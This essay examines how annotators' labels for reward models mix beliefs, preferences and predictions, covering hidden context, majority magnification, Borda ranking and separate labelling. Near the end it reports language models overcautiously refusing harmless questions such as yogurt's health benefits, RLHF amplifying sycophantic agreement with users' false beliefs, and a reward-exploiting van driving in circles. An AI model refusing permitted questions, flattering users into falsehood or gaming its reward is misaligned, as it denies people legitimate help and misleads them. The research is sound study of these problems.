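new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. With β = 1, the model would give the warm reply exactly as often as annotators chose it. The table uses β = 5.

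| Question | Annotators who choose the warm reply | Score gap | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which reply is better?" | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |
| "Which reply do you prefer?" | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| "Which reply would most users prefer?" | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 58.3% | 0.34 | 84% |

If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from the three groups, 58.3% of the labels favour the warm reply. The model then gives that reply 84% of the time, even though most people who were asked which reply is better chose the blunt one. Collecting more labels in the same proportions won't help, because the reward model already fits the mixture as well as it can.

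A small share of predictions can change which reply scores higher. If three quarters of annotators report which reply is better and one quarter predict which one users prefer, the warm reply gets half the labels (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%). If more than a quarter predict, the warm reply scores higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a label but never reaches the reward model. They tested its effect using the dataset that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic, in which some workers had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both. For each model, they measured how often it scored the harmful reply higher on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, and how often it agreed with people about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

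| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the ability to recognise helpful replies, but it scored the harmful reply higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The workers had answered two different questions, and the combined model's training data didn't indicate which question each label answered. This experiment mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but nobody seems to have run a similar one that mixes beliefs, preferences and predictions about the same responses.

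### How prediction magnifies a majority

When labellers correctly predict which reply the majority prefers, their labels leave out the minority's preference. If 55% of people prefer the warm reply and every labeller knows it, the labels will all favour that reply, and the Bradley–Terry formula can't fit unanimous labels with any finite gap between the two replies' rewards.

People rarely know the exact figures, so suppose instead that each annotator thinks of nine acquaintances, knows which reply each prefers, and chooses the one most of them prefer. If the acquaintances are a random sample, the chance that at least five prefer the warm reply is about 62%. The reward gap grows from 0.20 to 0.50, and at β = 5 the trained model gives the warm reply 92% of the time instead of 73%. With 101 acquaintances, about 84% of annotators would choose the warm reply and the gap would be 1.7.

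Condorcet's jury theorem explains why a large majority gives the developer good reason to think an answer is right when annotators have beliefs about a dose. The same arithmetic applies when annotators predict each other's taste, but the majority then shows only that most of them know which reply is more popular, and the labels don't show that 45% prefer the blunt reply.

Developers sometimes cause the same loss themselves. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce several annotators' labels to a single majority label before training. Doing so can change which response scores highest, as an example with a third reply shows. Let C be a friendly reply that also mentions the rent, and suppose that annotators rank the three replies as follows:

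- 55% prefer the warm reply to C, and C to the blunt reply
- 45% prefer C to the blunt reply, and the blunt reply to the warm one

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the reward model can give each response any score and all pairs are equally common in the data, it ranks responses by their average share of wins. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. C beats the warm reply 45% of the time and the blunt reply 100% of the time, averaging 72.5%. The warm reply beats each of the others 55% of the time, so C scores highest. If the developer first replaces each set of votes with the majority's choice, the warm reply wins both of its comparisons and ranks first.

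Annotators who know these figures and predict the majority's choice produce the same result. Their labels already reflect the majority vote, so the developer can't undo it by keeping every label. Whether C deserves to win is debatable. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours a compromise that nobody strongly objects to, and mention the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. A developer who wants to decide this has to know whether the annotators have already done so by predicting the majority.

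*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a failure in which a reward model's predicted probabilities approach 1 and its score gaps grow excessively, and proposes a penalty to limit this. With the penalty, unanimous predictions would produce a finite gap, but the gap would be the same whether 55% or 95% of people preferred the warm reply, so the model still wouldn't learn the size of the majority.

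### What a label is for

A developer's reason for consulting annotators determines which of these quantities she should want. Coyne distinguishes three roles for their judgments. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, they provide information about something independent of the designers, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave.

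Evidence gives the developer a reason to believe something, such as that a response is harmful, while authority gives her a reason to act even if the annotators are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has such authority, but he suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be guided by them. A government can do something similar by setting up an independent agency and then staying out of its decisions.

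Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Role | Whom to choose | A question that suits it | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' gold labels | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know", is this output true? | See whether annotators agree with one another | A single verdict may be enough |
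| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both of these checks | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this output? | Avoid both of these checks | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Coyne argues that some of these roles can't be combined. Annotators can't have independent authority if the designers dismiss them for disagreeing. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. They don't conflict if the designers simply want annotators to find the truth. Evidence and authority can go together. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because of how the court chose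 the jurors.

These roles concern how a developer should use a label, whereas report, expression and prediction concern what the annotator does in giving it. The two classifications only partly overlap. The extension role fits prediction best, since the annotator answers as she thinks the designers would, but designers who hire people who share their taste can let them give their own preferences. A developer who wants evidence about facts needs annotators to report on the responses. Evidence about a community can come from members who express their own preferences or from outsiders who predict them.

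Giving annotators authority works fairly well when their labels express preferences, because people can settle a question by voting without stating a fact. But asking what the system should be able to produce also encourages annotators to choose labels for their effect on the system, as people do when they label to teach it. Giving annotators authority works badly when their labels are predictions, because if every member of a representative group predicts the majority's choice, the minority's own preferences go uncounted even if no annotator is dismissed.

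### Whether vague instructions produce a mixture

Coyne argues that much preference data is a mixture of this kind. If the instructions don't make clear which role annotators should play, he says, some will try to follow the designers, some will apply an independent standard, and some will decide for themselves. He calls the result "fragmentation". His example is InstructGPT, whose annotators were instructed to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told by whose standards. He thinks many, if not most, instructions in the field have similar problems, and that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

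The charge is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Besides that one sentence, the InstructGPT annotators had rules about which quality to prioritize and a chat room where they could ask the researchers questions. Coyne himself says that researchers still need to find out how much instructions affect how annotators approach the task.

Disagreement between annotators is also a poor sign of fragmentation. In the invented café example, two annotators choose the same reply 52% of the time if both are asked which is better, 50.5% if both are asked which they prefer, and 68% if both are asked what most users prefer, for an average of 57%. Two annotators drawn from the mixture agree 51% of the time. Fragmentation lowers agreement by only six points here, and most of the disagreement would remain if every annotator understood the question the same way.

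A more direct method is to look for signs of hidden context in the labels themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses rather than from the width of those ranges. In one version of the method, the proportion was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method detected the mixture without any information about which question each worker had answered.

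Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" for themselves, so the higher figures for the separate sets may count against Coyne, but only weakly. The other version of the method gave only 0.63 for the helpfulness labels. The measure would also miss any fragmentation among annotators who understood the question differently but usually chose the same response. Those annotators might disagree only on unusual pairs like the café replies.

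### Asking about each quality separately

Coyne proposes collecting labels separately for each quality, using the method that suits it. Annotators would give evidence about whether a dose is correct. Members of a community, or people who know it well, would give evidence about what the community finds offensive. A representative group would have authority over whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. The developers could mostly decide matters of style, since they have a right to choose how their product sounds.

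For the café replies, this would mean asking people who understand business which reply gives sounder advice, and judging warmth of tone separately. The developer would then learn that the blunt reply is better on one quality and worse on the other, which she could not learn from any analysis of the pooled 58.3%. This requires more labels and training runs, though Coyne cites some experimental evidence that labels for separate aspects work better than overall ones.

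The developer still has to choose a single reply, and so must decide how much each quality counts. Coyne leaves this question open. He points out that an overall label already contains a weighting, which the annotator chooses and nobody records. He suggests asking which of the three roles annotators should play in deciding the weighting.

Adding the scores together also makes the result depend on how expert the annotators are. Suppose the developer takes the gaps of −0.41 for "better" and 0.20 for "prefer" from the café example and adds them using weights that sum to 1. The warm reply wins if the weight on "better" is below about 33%. Now suppose she hires more expert annotators, and only 25% of them say that the warm reply is better. The gap for "better" becomes −1.10, and the warm reply wins only if the weight is below about 15%. The replies and the developer's priorities are the same,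 but the new annotators see the blunt reply's advantage more easily. Before adding the scores, she would need to put them on a common scale, for instance by finding out how much soundness people would give up for a warmer tone.

Separate labels can also teach a reward model something other than the quality they name. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a 2026 paper on balancing several objectives, reports that when a harmlessness reward model based on data from Bai and colleagues dominated training, language models refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. That reward model gave the refusals high scores, while another that wasn't used in training penalised them. The problem didn't arise with a second dataset, in which the prompts really were harmful and refusing was the right response.

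### Whether it is enough to predict the labels

An engineer might reply that a reward model is a tool for predicting choices, so what the labels mean doesn't matter in practice if the model predicts people's choices about new pairs and training on its scores produces a chatbot people like.

The best support for this view comes from a case in which misunderstanding the labels did little harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people compare paths by regret, as the delivery-van drivers apparently did, while the developer assumes that they are adding up points. The scores the developer learns then measure how far each move falls short of the best one available, so the best move in any position scores 0 and every other move scores less. A van that maximizes its total score will still always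 make the best moves, as the developer wanted.

This result is exact only if the scores are exact. If errors give some moves a score above 0, the van may gain by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues found that the misunderstanding wasn't particularly harmful once they had fixed this problem, though it was still less efficient than using the scores correctly. All the labels in these experiments were simulated. The conclusion also depends on both interpretations leading to the same driving, whereas the questions about the café replies lead to different replies.

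Sun and colleagues defend the related view that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If a system generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, changing the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same. The size of a gap between scores would then be unimportant, and so would much of the magnification that prediction causes. This view is less convincing for the kind of training in the café table, where gaps of 0.20 and 1.39 lead to very different behaviour. *ResponseRank* (2025) also found, in simulated control tasks, that reward models which learned the strength of preferences were generally more accurate than ordinary Bradley–Terry models and led to better behaviour. The view also depends on there being a right order, and for the café replies the developer has to decide which question determines it.

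The view that prediction is enough is harder to defend when training takes the system beyond the cases that annotators labelled. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, during training, a reward model scores only what the language model currently produces, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may be misleading. Suppose that in 95% of labelled pairs the warmer reply is also the more useful one. A reward model that recognises only warmth will look very accurate on those pairs. But training pushes the language model towards the replies that score highest, and these may be rare in the labelled data, such as replies that are very warm but useless.

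The yogurt refusals look like an example. A defender can fairly answer that the reward model had failed to predict what people would choose, and that developers should test it on more relevant cases. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also stresses evaluating reward models on prompts close to those used in training. Developers could also collect new labels as the language model changes. Annotators who saw it refuse to discuss yogurt would presumably mark the refusal down, at least if asked to judge helpfulness.

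A reward model can predict every choice as well as possible and still make the language model less truthful, if the labels favour replies that agree with users' false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this tendency to agree in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give any scores, and consider prompts in which the user has said something false. Under weak optimisation, training makes the model agree more often if replies that agree have a higher average score than replies that correct the user. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, this happens whenever the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one are above zero.

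The condition concerns log-odds, which give a lot of weight to near-unanimous choices. Suppose agreeing replies beat correcting replies 60% of the time in nine tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average log-odds are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so weak optimisation reduces agreement. Because predictions easily become near-unanimous, annotators who predict can influence the average out of proportion to their number.

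Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour false agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased false agreement on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. The 30–40% may not hold for replies that models give naturally, since the replies in the first test were written on instruction, but the scores did predict whether optimisation would increase or reduce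 false agreement.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what annotators meant by their labels. If they were expressing a liking for agreement, the reward model has learned what they like, and a chatbot that agrees with users is giving them what they chose. If they meant to report which reply was more accurate, the same scores are wrong. Testing the model's predictions on new labels from the same people can't show which reading is right, because those labels would contain the same bias. Similarly, the classifiers that Balagopalan and colleagues trained looked better or worse depending on which question's answers were treated as correct. A developer would have to check some replies against the facts if the goal is accuracy, or ask users if the goal is to please them.
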